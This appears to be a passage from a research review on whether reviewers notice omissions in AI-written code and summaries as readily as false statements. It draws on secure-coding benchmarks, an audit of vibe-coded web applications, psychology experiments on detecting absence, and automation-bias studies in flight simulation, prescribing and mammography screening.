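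*BaxBench* (2025) has models write the server side of a web application from scratch in 392 tasks, which combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. Even the best of the 11 models originally tested rarely produced code that was both correct and secure. Newer models do better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) cites a published rate of 56% for Claude Opus 4.5 and reports 61% in its own, smaller rerun. Both rates are far above the 25% for Claude Fable 5, a later model, on the newer benchmark, so much of the difference probably comes from the tasks.

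The BaxBench rerun also shows that extra checks can be mistakes. When the researchers gave the model security requirements, it failed six tasks that it had passed without them. In four of the six, the code was stricter than the task required. One program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Another would not start because the benchmark's secret key had only 11 characters. Both rules would suit many real websites, so whether leaving them out is an omission depends on the reference standard.

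### Why models leave the checks out

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested models with 6,382 questions on secure coding practices, drawn from two established sets of guidelines. The models scored far above chance, and those that scored higher also tended to write more secure code. But the models often failed to apply principles that they could explain.

Wu, Ge and colleagues reran four of their models with one extra sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, by 15.6 percentage points for Qwen3.8-Max and by 16.9 for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points. Nothing else in the tasks changed, so the first three models must have been able to write many of the protections they had left out. Scores for information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed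 among the lowest, which suggests that a general reminder does little when the model has to work out a rule about particular data or destinations.

Zhao and colleagues found a smaller gain from more specific help. Telling the agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure from 11.8% to 15.1%, but the share of working solutions fell slightly. Their agents had already received a general security reminder and ran on older models, so there may have been less to gain.

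### Applications already in use

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited applications already on the public internet, whereas benchmarks measure code that nobody has deployed. In vibe coding, a person describes the software in plain language and an AI agent writes it, often with little human review. The team collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and sampled 200 publicly accessible web applications from them.

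Four AI audits of each application produced 11,150 raw reports. Two of the researchers reviewed what was left after merging duplicates and testing whether the flaws were exploitable, and accepted 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one. Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 vulnerabilities in 64% of the applications. The sample contains no human-written applications for comparison.

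Deng and colleagues also classified how each vulnerability arose. In the largest group, 658 vulnerabilities (55.5%), the agent broke necessary security rules that the user had not stated, such as checking permissions on the server. Another 110 arose when the agent protected one part of the program but not others that needed the same protection. In one case, it added a key check for new functions but left 11 older ones unprotected. A further 50 came from unfinished work, such as a login page with a note to add the password check later.

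Together these groups make up 69% of the vulnerabilities. That is probably the best available estimate of the share that are omissions, but it is rough, because Deng and colleagues sorted them by cause, and a program can break an unstated rule by doing something wrong rather than by leaving something out. The other groups contain clearer mistakes, such as storing login credentials in an easily reversed encoding.

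The researchers then recreated the conditions that had led to 70 of the vulnerabilities and had newer models repeat the work. With the standard set-up, GPT-5.6 Terra reintroduced the vulnerability in 25.7% of runs. In cases that involved unstated rules, the rate was 24.2%. It fell to 6.1% when the user asked for production-ready code, but stayed at 24.2% when the user asked the agent to review its changes. Asking an agent to check its work may not help if it doesn't know what to look for, although only 22 of the 70 cases involved unstated rules.

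A real incident involved a gap very similar to the one in the invoice example. Lovable is a service that builds websites from plain-language descriptions. The databases behind these sites rely on row-level security, a set of rules about which users may see which rows of a table. According to the vulnerability record CVE-2025-48757, which Deng and colleagues cite, the rules were insufficient, so attackers could get at users' data without logging in. The record gives a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. "Insufficient" can mean that a rule was missing or too weak, but either way the sites could appear to work normally for their owners.

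### Are omissions special to AI code?

Programmers worried about omissions long before AI wrote code. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) distinguishes omissions in the code, the design and the requirements. The missing ownership check in the invoice function could be any of these, depending on whether the programmer forgot the rule, the designer left it out, or nobody asked for it.

*Field Studies on Resilience*, by Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, has the most useful figures on human-written software. It examines the corrections to 668 faults in 12 open-source programs, including the text editor Vim and the Linux kernel. It classifies a fault as missing code if the correction added something, wrong code if the correction altered something, and extraneous code if the correction removed something.

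| Kind of fault | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 429 | 64.2% |
| Wrong | 221 | 33.1% |
| Extraneous | 18 | 2.7% |

The proportions depended on the kind of code. Among faults in checks and conditions, 113 were omissions and 53 were mistakes. Among faults in the information passed between parts of a program, 38 were mistakes and 11 were omissions.

The same researchers also studied 655 security corrections in six web applications, including WordPress and Drupal. About 76% added a missing call to a function, usually one that cleans or validates data from outside the program. All the corrections concerned SQL injection or cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, so the 76% figure doesn't cover missing permission checks.

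These studies probably overstate the share of omissions among all the faults programmers make. They include only faults that survived testing and reached users, and testing tends to miss faults like the one in the invoice function. The classification may also favour omissions. Duraes and colleagues counted 140 of 193 SQL injection faults as missing function calls because the corrections added a call to clean the input. Duarte and colleagues instead treat SQL injection as something unsafe that is present in the code. A reviewer could see the user's text entering the database command, even if the fix is to add something.

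*A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) compares AI-written functions with reference versions and similarly divides the weaknesses into missing checks and errors. But none of these studies applies one classification to both human and AI code written for the same tasks. The 69% from the vibe-coded applications and the 64% from older software come from different definitions and different kinds of program, so they can't settle whether AI produces somewhat more omissions. They also give no reason to think that omissions are unique to AI code.

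Some omissions in AI code may be copied from human code. Wu, Ge and colleagues had security experts examine 20 failed attempts by each model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including its vulnerability.

The larger difference may come after someone writes the code. Half of the applications that Deng and colleagues collected had their first and last recorded changes within about eight days of each other, and many people who build software this way have little programming experience. A conventional project has more stages at which someone might ask who owns the invoice, although only experiments on code review can show how often reviewers do.

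## Psychology experiments on noticing what is absent

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied whether people notice what is absent, using shapes, letters, drawings and lists rather than AI drafts. In most of their experiments, people noticed or used the presence of something more easily than its absence. But the size of the difference varies widely, and in some experiments the effect reverses.

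### Searching for a missing line

In Treisman and Souther's *Search Asymmetry* (1985), eight students looked at cards showing one, six or twelve circles. In one condition, the target was a circle with a short vertical line through its lower edge among plain circles, and in the other it was a plain circle among circles with lines. Half the cards contained the target, and the students pressed one key if they saw it and another if they did not.

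Students had to tell the same two shapes apart in both conditions, but their search times were very different. Each extra circle on the card added about 4 milliseconds to the time they took to find the circle with the line, and about 20 milliseconds to the time they took to find the plain one. When they looked for a plain circle on a card that had none, each extra circle added 39 milliseconds. This pattern would be expected if students checked the circles one at a time, because they would have to check all of them to be sure that none was plain, but only half of them on average to find a plain one.

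With twelve circles on the card, students overlooked the plain circle 13.9% of the time. Error rates were below 4% everywhere else.

Treisman and Souther argue that the visual system registers simple features, such as a line, across the whole scene at once, so one circle with a line stands out among plain circles without any search. When every circle but one has a line, the viewer has to work out which one lacks it. These students also knew exactly which feature would be missing, whereas a reviewer usually does not.

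### Learning a rule about something absent

People and animals learn a rule more easily when it depends on something being present than on something being absent, which is called the feature-positive effect. Jenkins and Sainsbury first described it in pigeons in 1969, and Newman, Wolff and Hearst tested college students in 1980. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes a typical task. Participants saw a series of cards, each with four symbols such as a triangle, a square or a circle. They guessed whether each card was "good" and then learned whether they were right. For some participants, a card was good if it had a triangle, and for others, if it had no triangle. Participants took an average of 17.8 cards to discover the rule about presence and 62.9 to discover the rule about absence.

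Newman and colleagues found the feature positive effect in all six of their experiments, which differed in material, feedback and instructions, according to Eerland's *The Feature Positive Effect in Legal Decision Making* (2012). McCann, Dykeman and colleagues also found it with a less obvious feature, a match between two letters on one side of a card (*Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, 1986).

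The effect is smaller in some later work. Richardson and Massel (1982), whose study Rassin summarises, gave the same people both kinds of rule. Participants needed 39 trials to learn that a symbol's presence mattered and 59 to learn that its absence did. The difference disappeared when they learned the presence rule first and the absence rule then used the same symbol, probably because they already suspected that symbol.

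Rassin gave 82 undergraduates ten puzzles. Each was a page with ten groups of symbols, some of which included a picture of a cat, and the students had to work out which symbol's presence or absence predicted the cat. On average, they solved 2.93 of the five puzzles in which a symbol's presence predicted the cat and 2.52 of the five in which a symbol's absence did. About 40% did better on the presence puzzles, 40% did equally well on both kinds, and 20% did better on the absence puzzles. When another group took the test twice, five weeks apart, the correlation between their scores was only 0.34, so a person who does better on the presence puzzles once may not do so again.

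The difference may be small because Rassin's students could see all ten groups of symbols at once and had no time limit, while Newman's participants saw cards one after another. The two studies also used different puzzles and scored them differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Comparing an original with an altered copy

Reviewing a summary is more like comparing two versions of something than learning a rule. Agostinelli, Sherman, Fazio and Hearst (1986), whose work Eerland describes, showed people line drawings of objects such as a car. Later they showed each person another drawing and asked whether it was the same as the first. Some of the later drawings had an added detail and others were missing one.

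When people did not know a memory test was coming, they noticed additions more often than deletions and were better at identifying what had changed. When they did know, they noticed deletions more often.

Agostinelli and colleagues suggest that people who were not expecting a test concentrated on the new drawing and compared it with their memory of the original, so they noticed an added detail because nothing in memory matched it. People who were expecting a test, they think, concentrated on the original and compared the new drawing with it, so they noticed what the new drawing lacked.

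This may be the most relevant laboratory result for reviewers. A reviewer who goes through the draft and checks each statement against the source is like the people who were not expecting a test, while one who goes through the source and looks for each point in the draft is like the people who were. If the explanation is right, omissions are hard to notice partly because of the direction of the comparison, which a reviewer can change.

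Other comparison studies disagree about whether additions or deletions are easier to spot. Children aged five to eight identified more additions than deletions after studying a picture for 20 seconds, and so did adults in a later study. But Mondy and Coltheart, in *Detection and identification of change in naturalistic scenes*, note that earlier studies of line drawings conflict. In some, people identified the deletion of part of an object more often than its addition, while in others they identified the addition of a whole object more often than its deletion.

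Healy (1981) asked readers to circle every spelling error in two prose passages. Some misprints removed part of a letter's shape, such as "c" in place of "e", and others added to it, such as "o" in place of "c". Readers missed more of the misprints that removed something. But both kinds leave a wrong letter on the page that a careful reader can find, so the result is weak evidence about whether readers notice missing words or sentences.

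### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the best-known experiment on incomplete lists in 1978 and described it again in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). The experiment used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways a system can fail, to show why a car might not start. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks in places such as nuclear power plants.

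The full diagram had six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. It also had a seventh category for "all other problems". The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays each category caused. Two other groups saw the diagram with three branches removed. The researchers told every group that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

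People who see a shortened diagram should add the share of the missing causes to "all other problems". People with the full diagram attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. People whose diagram left out the first three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8% to other problems.

| Group | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if people had fully adjusted |
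|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students adjusted, but by far too little. Their estimate for other problems nearly doubled with one shortened diagram and nearly tripled with the other. Yet they moved only about 16% of the missing causes' share to that category in one case and 28% in the other. They assigned most of the rest to the causes still shown. For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% when the starting system, ignition and mischief were left off.

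A second study produced the same result, and people with a shortened diagram also thought a starting failure of any kind was less likely than people with the full diagram did. An incomplete list of risks can therefore make the overall risk look smaller, which is worrying for anyone who approves AI-written summaries of side effects.

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. But with the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into other problems, compared with 16% for the students. The groups of mechanics were small, so this difference is uncertain, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened list, though they still did not adjust completely.

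Slovic and colleagues explain the result by availability, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested that explanation alongside two others, ambiguity and credibility. Ambiguity could matter if people were unsure where a cause belonged and counted, say, a worn starter motor under "battery". Credibility could matter if people assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. A reviewer may make the same assumption about an AI summary, which is reasonable if the source usually includes what matters.

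### Omission neglect

Consumer researchers use the term omission neglect for people's tendency to judge a product without allowing for what its description leaves out. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, summarise their 1992 experiment with cameras. People with little or moderate knowledge of cameras gave similar ratings, with similar confidence, whether the description listed a few good features or many. Experts were less likely to be overconfident. People given a short description rated the camera more cautiously only when they were aware that important information was missing.

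In the first of the 2003 paper's three new experiments, 171 undergraduates spent 90 seconds reading four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, and others about its gears and brakes, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers then took the comments away and asked the students to list the features that matter most in judging any bicycle. On average, the students listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four that only the other group had read about.

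The description had influenced the students' standard for judging a description. A reviewer could make the same mistake by taking their idea of a complete summary from the AI summary they are reviewing.

The effect was smaller among students who knew more about bicycles. The 91 who knew least listed, on average, 2.31 of the features they had read about and 1.00 of the others. The 18 who did best on a bicycle quiz listed 2.22 and 1.78, a difference small enough to be chance. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues conclude that only the experts were fairly even-handed, but 18 people spread over several conditions is a small sample.

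The effect was also smaller when a second product with different features was described, which gave people something to compare with, and when people thought about their criteria before they saw the product. Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people were more sensitive to missing information when they thought in concrete rather than abstract terms.

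Noticing a gap does not guarantee a better judgement. Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) explain in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that consumers who realise information is missing often fill the gap with a guess, which makes them more confident. For example, a reader who notices that the blood-pressure summary does not mention side effects might conclude that there were none.

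People can also give too little weight to an absence they are told about. Eerland and Rassin (2012) had law students read a case file about a fistfight. Some students read that investigators had found the suspect's fingerprints on the victims' clothes, and others read that investigators had looked and found none. Successful searches changed the students' judgements of guilt more than unsuccessful ones did, although Eerland and Rassin say their findings only partly confirmed this effect. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Eerland, Post and colleagues, 2012), a similar study with eye tracking, found the effect in what readers remembered and used. Giving less weight to missing fingerprints may be partly sensible, because a suspect can easily touch clothes without leaving usable prints.

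### An omission must first be thought of

Much of this evidence could have the same explanation. Reviewers can check a false statement, such as the wrong figure in the blood-pressure example, when they read it, but they have to think of an omission, such as the fainting that the draft left out, before they can check for it. The same would apply to an AI model checking the draft.

Rassin similarly explains the feature-positive effect by saying that people only have to recognise a symbol that is present, but have to recall one that is absent. Rassin adds that nobody has tested this explanation or its main alternatives.

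Failing to think of the missing item explains some of the experiments better than others. It fits the students who saw a shortened fault tree well, because they had to think of the ignition for themselves. Treisman and Souther's students already knew what they were looking for but had difficulty finding it. The law students did not have to think of the missing fingerprints because the case file mentioned them. Honeybees also show the feature-positive effect, and it is hard to believe that they do so because they fail to think of possibilities. There are probably other reasons why absence is harder to notice.

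If this explanation is right, the gap between how well reviewers notice mistakes and how well they notice omissions should shrink when they can see the source, because they can recognise an important fact there instead of recalling it. The source should help much less if they open it only to confirm claims in the draft, as the results with altered drawings suggest. Even reviewers who go through the whole source have to compare it with the draft fact by fact, and may still overlook something, as the students did with the plain circle.

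Expertise should shrink the gap too, because experts know what usually belongs in a document. The results for mechanics and for students who knew about bicycles support this, but also suggest that some of the gap remains. Experts should do best with omissions that are predictable from the type of document. A doctor expects a drug summary to mention side effects, but can't know from training that a particular patient had mentioned a recent trip abroad.

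A list of expected items, such as the full fault tree, should help for the same reason. People attributed 39% of the failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief when the diagram included them, but mostly overlooked these causes when it did not. The same experiment also points to a risk that people may give even less thought to whatever an incomplete list leaves out. Trials with real reviewers are needed to establish how well lists work as a remedy.

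A general warning that something may be missing should help less than naming the missing item. The students with shortened fault trees had such a warning and still adjusted too little, but every group had the same warning, so the experiment can't show whether it made any difference. In the camera study, awareness of missing information made people more cautious. Caution is useful to someone deciding whether to buy a camera, but a reviewer correcting a draft also needs to know which fact is missing.

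### What the laboratory tasks leave out

The laboratory materials were much smaller than the documents that people review. Treisman and Souther's largest display had twelve circles, and the full fault tree had seven categories. In Asgari and colleagues' study, doctors searched transcripts for information missing from the notes. The transcripts averaged about 110 sentences, most of which did not need to be in the notes. A reviewer of a real document has to judge what matters as well as what is missing.

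Most participants were students, and a wrong answer had little or no consequence for them. A doctor responsible for a note might check it more carefully, or might have less time to check it.

The tasks also did not involve fluent drafts. An "all other problems" line in a fault tree prompts people to think about what else might go wrong, and a well-written paragraph has no such line. Omissions could be harder to notice in fluent prose than they were in the laboratory, although these experiments did not test that.

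None of the experiments asked people to find false statements and missing facts of equal importance in the same text, so the students' 13.9% miss rate for plain circles can't be used to estimate how often a doctor would miss a side effect.

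## Automation-bias experiments in cockpits, prescribing and screening

Automation-bias experiments resemble the review of AI work more closely than puzzles with circles and symbols do, because participants use an imperfect computer aid and make the final decision themselves. They often missed problems the aid did not flag (automation-bias omission errors) and followed its wrong advice (automation-bias commission errors). Which type of error looks worse depends on the task and on whether one counts all errors or only those the aid added.

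### The flight simulation

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who did the same simulated flight tasks with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's detailed report to NASA, eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. Their main task was to use a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the plane passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone. These events happened 100 times in all. If a student didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after 10 seconds.

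For half the students, an automated aid on the same screen announced events and told them what to do. It was right about 88 of the 100 events. It failed to announce six, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%). Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six (3%), so people who had to watch the gauges themselves noticed the events easily. Pressing the wrong button still counted as noticing an event. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

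One sentence in the NASA report puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six works out to 59% accuracy. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), an account of the published paper, reports that 41% of unannounced events were missed and that the error rate on wrong instructions was 65%. The sentence in the NASA report therefore probably applies the 65% figure to the wrong events.

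The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students who did not. They underestimated how reliable it was, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Errors of both kinds were less common among students who thought it gave wrong instructions more often, and more common among those who felt that it took over responsibility for the gauges and map.

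Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the pilots said the message alone was not enough reason to shut an engine down.

### Why people followed wrong instructions

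The students might have followed wrong instructions because they did not look at the gauges, or because they looked and believed the computer anyway. Skitka tested the second possibility with a written scenario. Seventy students read 18 versions in which a flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing, and chose which engine to shut down in each. The versions varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

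On average, the students favoured neither source, and they usually followed whichever one the scenario described as more reliable. Skitka concludes that students in the flight simulation had mostly failed to check the gauges. That is probably only part of the explanation, because some people in other experiments looked at all the information they needed and still followed wrong advice.

If reviewers accept errors mainly because they don't check, a reviewer who accepts the false 16 mmHg in the blood-pressure summary might well reject it after seeing the 6 in the report beside it. Software could help by showing the matching source sentence next to each claim in a draft, but this wouldn't help reviewers notice that the summary leaves out the fainting.

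### Warnings, prompts and a second crew member

In a follow-up experiment, Skitka's team tested whether simple measures would reduce these errors. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Each student received one of three kinds of training. The first group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and the second learned that they must. The third group also learned about automation bias, including both kinds of error and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

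Across all the groups, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54%). Training about automation bias measurably reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed, but not the number of events they missed. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those who learned that they could check and 3.31 for those who learned that they must. The second crew member and the "Verify" prompt had no measurable effect on either error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the published version.

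The prompt could hardly have helped with unannounced events, since it appeared only with an instruction. But the training about automation bias did tell students to watch the gauges when the aid announced nothing. The training may have failed because people must keep watching without a reminder to notice an unannounced event, whereas a wrong instruction gives them something to check.

The result does not rule out an effect of training on missed events. Students missed fewer than two of the six on average, which left less room for improvement than there was with the wrong instructions, and a small effect could have gone undetected. Training also did not fully prevent students from following wrong instructions, since trained students still followed 43% of them.

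The European Union's AI Act calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias. If the training result carries over, that awareness should help them reject some wrong advice but may do little to help them notice problems that the system does not flag.

A second reviewer may not help much either, although the co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work on while they watched the gauges. They were more like busy colleagues countersigning a note than reviewers whose only job is to check it.

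### Prescribing with wrong alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both kinds of error against a baseline. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe medicines for nine invented patients. Each patient came with a short history and a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. The prescribing system included a standard drug reference.

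Each student worked on three patients without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with wrong ones. The correct alerts warned about the dangerous medicine. In the wrong-alert cases, the system did not warn about the dangerous medicine and falsely warned about a safe one. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the drug reference.

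| What the student did | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts | Rise from no alerts to wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to catch the dangerous medicine (automation-bias omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% | 28.7 points |
| Left out the safe medicine (automation-bias commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% | 56.9 points |

When the alerts were wrong, failing to catch the dangerous medicine was the more common error, at 77.8% against 64.3%. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the three versions of the task, the one in which the researchers interrupted the students.

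Compared with the baseline, however, wrong alerts added about twice as many percentage points to the rate at which students left out safe medicines as to the rate at which they missed dangerous ones. Even without alerts, students missed almost half of the dangerous medicines, perhaps because they had little experience of prescribing. They rarely left out a safe medicine unless an alert told them to.

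Comparing the rises in error rates is also unfair, because a rate that starts at 49.1% can rise by only 50.9 points, while one that starts at 7.4% can rise by 92.6. A third measure, the share of the students' correct decisions that was lost, avoids this problem. Students caught 50.9% of the dangerous medicines without alerts and 22.2% with wrong alerts, a loss of 56%. They prescribed 92.6% of the safe medicines without alerts and 35.7% with wrong alerts, a loss of 61%. By this measure, missing warnings and false warnings did about equal damage.

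A hospital that wants to know how many dangerous prescriptions get through needs the rate under wrong alerts. To decide whether to install the alerts, it needs the comparison with no alerts and also has to weigh how often the alerts are right, since correct alerts cut the share of dangerous medicines missed from 49.1% to 8.3%.

In the flight simulation, following wrong instructions was the more common error on either measure. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, a rise of 38 points over the 3% baseline, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. The 65% figure has no true baseline, since students without the aid had no instructions to follow. The results probably differ from those of the prescribing experiment because the tasks differed in difficulty. A gauge in its red zone is easy to see, but recognising a dangerous medicine takes knowledge or a search of the drug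 reference. When people would often miss a problem without the aid, the raw rate of missed problems will be high whether or not the aid makes it worse.

The labels in this experiment are also nearly the reverse of those for errors in a draft. Students made an automation-bias omission error when they left a dangerous medicine in the prescription, which is a mistake in the document, and a commission error when they left out a medicine the patient needed, which is an omission in the document. The 77.8% figure therefore doesn't measure how often people overlook missing medicines.

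### Cancers that the software did not mark

In breast cancer screening, specialists called readers examine mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, and decide which women to call back for more tests. Some use software that marks suspicious areas. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately included many cancers on which the software had failed. The readers did unexpectedly badly, so the team asked 19 others to examine the same mammograms without the software.

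| What the software did | Number of cancers | Share called back by readers with the software | Share called back by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Readers with and without the software differed most on the mammograms it left unmarked. A panel of experienced readers judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms. With those six excluded, readers who used the software called back 33% of the women whose cancers it had not marked, compared with 54% for readers who didn't use it.

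The software may not account for the whole difference. The two groups were different people, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Readers without the software also did better on the cancers that it marked correctly, though that difference could be chance. They called back slightly more healthy women, so some of their higher detection rate may have come from a greater willingness to call anyone back.

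An earlier trial allows a fairer comparison, because 50 readers each examined 180 cases both with and without the software. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the reports on the cancer cases to see which areas the readers had marked, and analysed the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed.

Readers were 4.7 percentage points less likely to mark a cancerous area when the software had failed to mark it correctly than when they worked without the software. They were 12.3 points more likely to mark a harmless area when the software had marked it, but many of those marks showed only slight suspicion. For areas that readers thought suspicious enough to justify more tests, the changes were 3.7 points down for the unmarked cancers and 4.9 points up for the harmless areas. So the two errors increased by similar amounts, both far smaller than the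 increases in the student experiments.

The original trial had found no significant effect of the software on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, suggest that gains and losses cancelled out. With the software, the detection rate for the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy cases, while the rate for the 15 harder cancers fell by 14.5 points among the six best readers. The second result should be replicated before anyone relies on it, because it comes from only six readers and Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing line between the groups after looking at the data.

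### Is it complacency?

In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) think complacency is too simple an explanation for missed problems, though many researchers use it. They describe three ways a reader could miss a cancer that the software did not mark. The reader might stop searching too early, take the lack of a mark on a suspicious area as a sign that it is harmless, or become less cautious about borderline areas in general, expecting the software to mark the ones that matter.

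In the last two cases, the reader has seen the cancer and misjudged it. Relying on the absence of a mark can be reasonable, because the software in these studies marked many harmless areas but missed few cancers in ordinary use. An unmarked mammogram was therefore good evidence that a woman did not have breast cancer.

Reviewers of AI drafts could make the same misjudgement. A doctor might remember that a patient fainted, see that the note doesn't mention it, and decide that it can't have mattered much because the AI left it out. A detection rate alone would not distinguish this doctor from one who never noticed the gap, though the first needs a reason to trust their own judgement and the second needs to see the missing fact.

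### Recent experiments with AI aids

Two experiments from 2026 measured how often people follow wrong AI advice, but not how often they miss something the AI does not flag. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI model's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but at a rate of about 7%, experts abandoned initially correct judgements after seeing wrong AI estimates. Under time pressure, this happened no more often, but the resulting errors were larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

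The 7% is far below the 65% in the flight simulation, partly because it counts only cases in which an expert was right at first and then changed their answer.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw a recommendation that might contradict it, and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The researchers acknowledge that they could not assess omission errors, because participants could not correct an answer without first seeing a recommendation.

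This design is convenient because it records the person's own judgement before the AI can influence it. But an aid that always gives an answer never leaves a problem unflagged. If people in such experiments rarely follow wrong advice, that is not evidence that they would notice what an AI leaves out.

### How far the results apply to drafts

In all these tasks, the participants had the problem in front of them, and only the warning was absent or wrong. The dangerous medicine was on the list, and most of the cancers were visible on the film. But a reviewer who reads only an AI draft does not see the facts it leaves out.

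The flight simulation may still be a useful comparison for someone who used to write summaries and now reviews AI drafts. Anyone who writes the blood-pressure summary has to read the report and will probably come across the fainting, much as students without the aid had to watch the gauges. Someone who starts from a draft may read less of the report. They could miss more than the students with the aid did, because rereading a report takes minutes and checking a gauge takes a second. But a report doesn't disappear after 10 seconds, and a reviewer doesn't have to operate a joystick at the same time. These experiments can't show which difference matters more.

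The wrong instructions more closely resemble mistakes in a draft, because participants had a false instruction and the evidence against it at the same time. In both flight experiments, participants followed more than half of the wrong instructions. Reviewers may therefore miss many mistakes too, so a low detection rate for omissions would not by itself show that omissions are harder to notice.

Studies whose participants have little at stake may exaggerate all these effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four, all of which tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work. The studies that did find the bias in experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it. The modest changes in the mammography trial, where the readers were professionals, fit this pattern.

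The results apply most directly where a second program checks the draft. A hospital might add a tool that highlights statements in an AI-written note that the transcript does not support. This tool would resemble the prescribing alerts. A doctor might take a note without highlights to be correct and complete, even if the tool never looks for missing facts. In the prescribing experiment, students caught fewer than half as many dangerous medicines when alerts failed to warn them as when they had no alerts.

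Better tools might not remove this problem. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on automation when it was more accurate, which made its rare failures harder to detect. A more accurate tool would leave fewer errors in the notes, but doctors might catch a smaller share of them.

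## How to measure detection of omissions against planted false statements

To compare how often people notice omissions and false statements, researchers can plant both kinds of error in copies of one draft.

### Three versions of one draft

Take the blood-pressure summary again. The researchers edit one fact, the fainting, to get three versions:

- Complete: "The drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg in 48 adults under 50. Two stopped taking it after fainting."
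- Fact removed: "The drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg in 48 adults under 50."
- Fact falsified: "The drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg in 48 adults under 50. Two stopped taking it after headaches."

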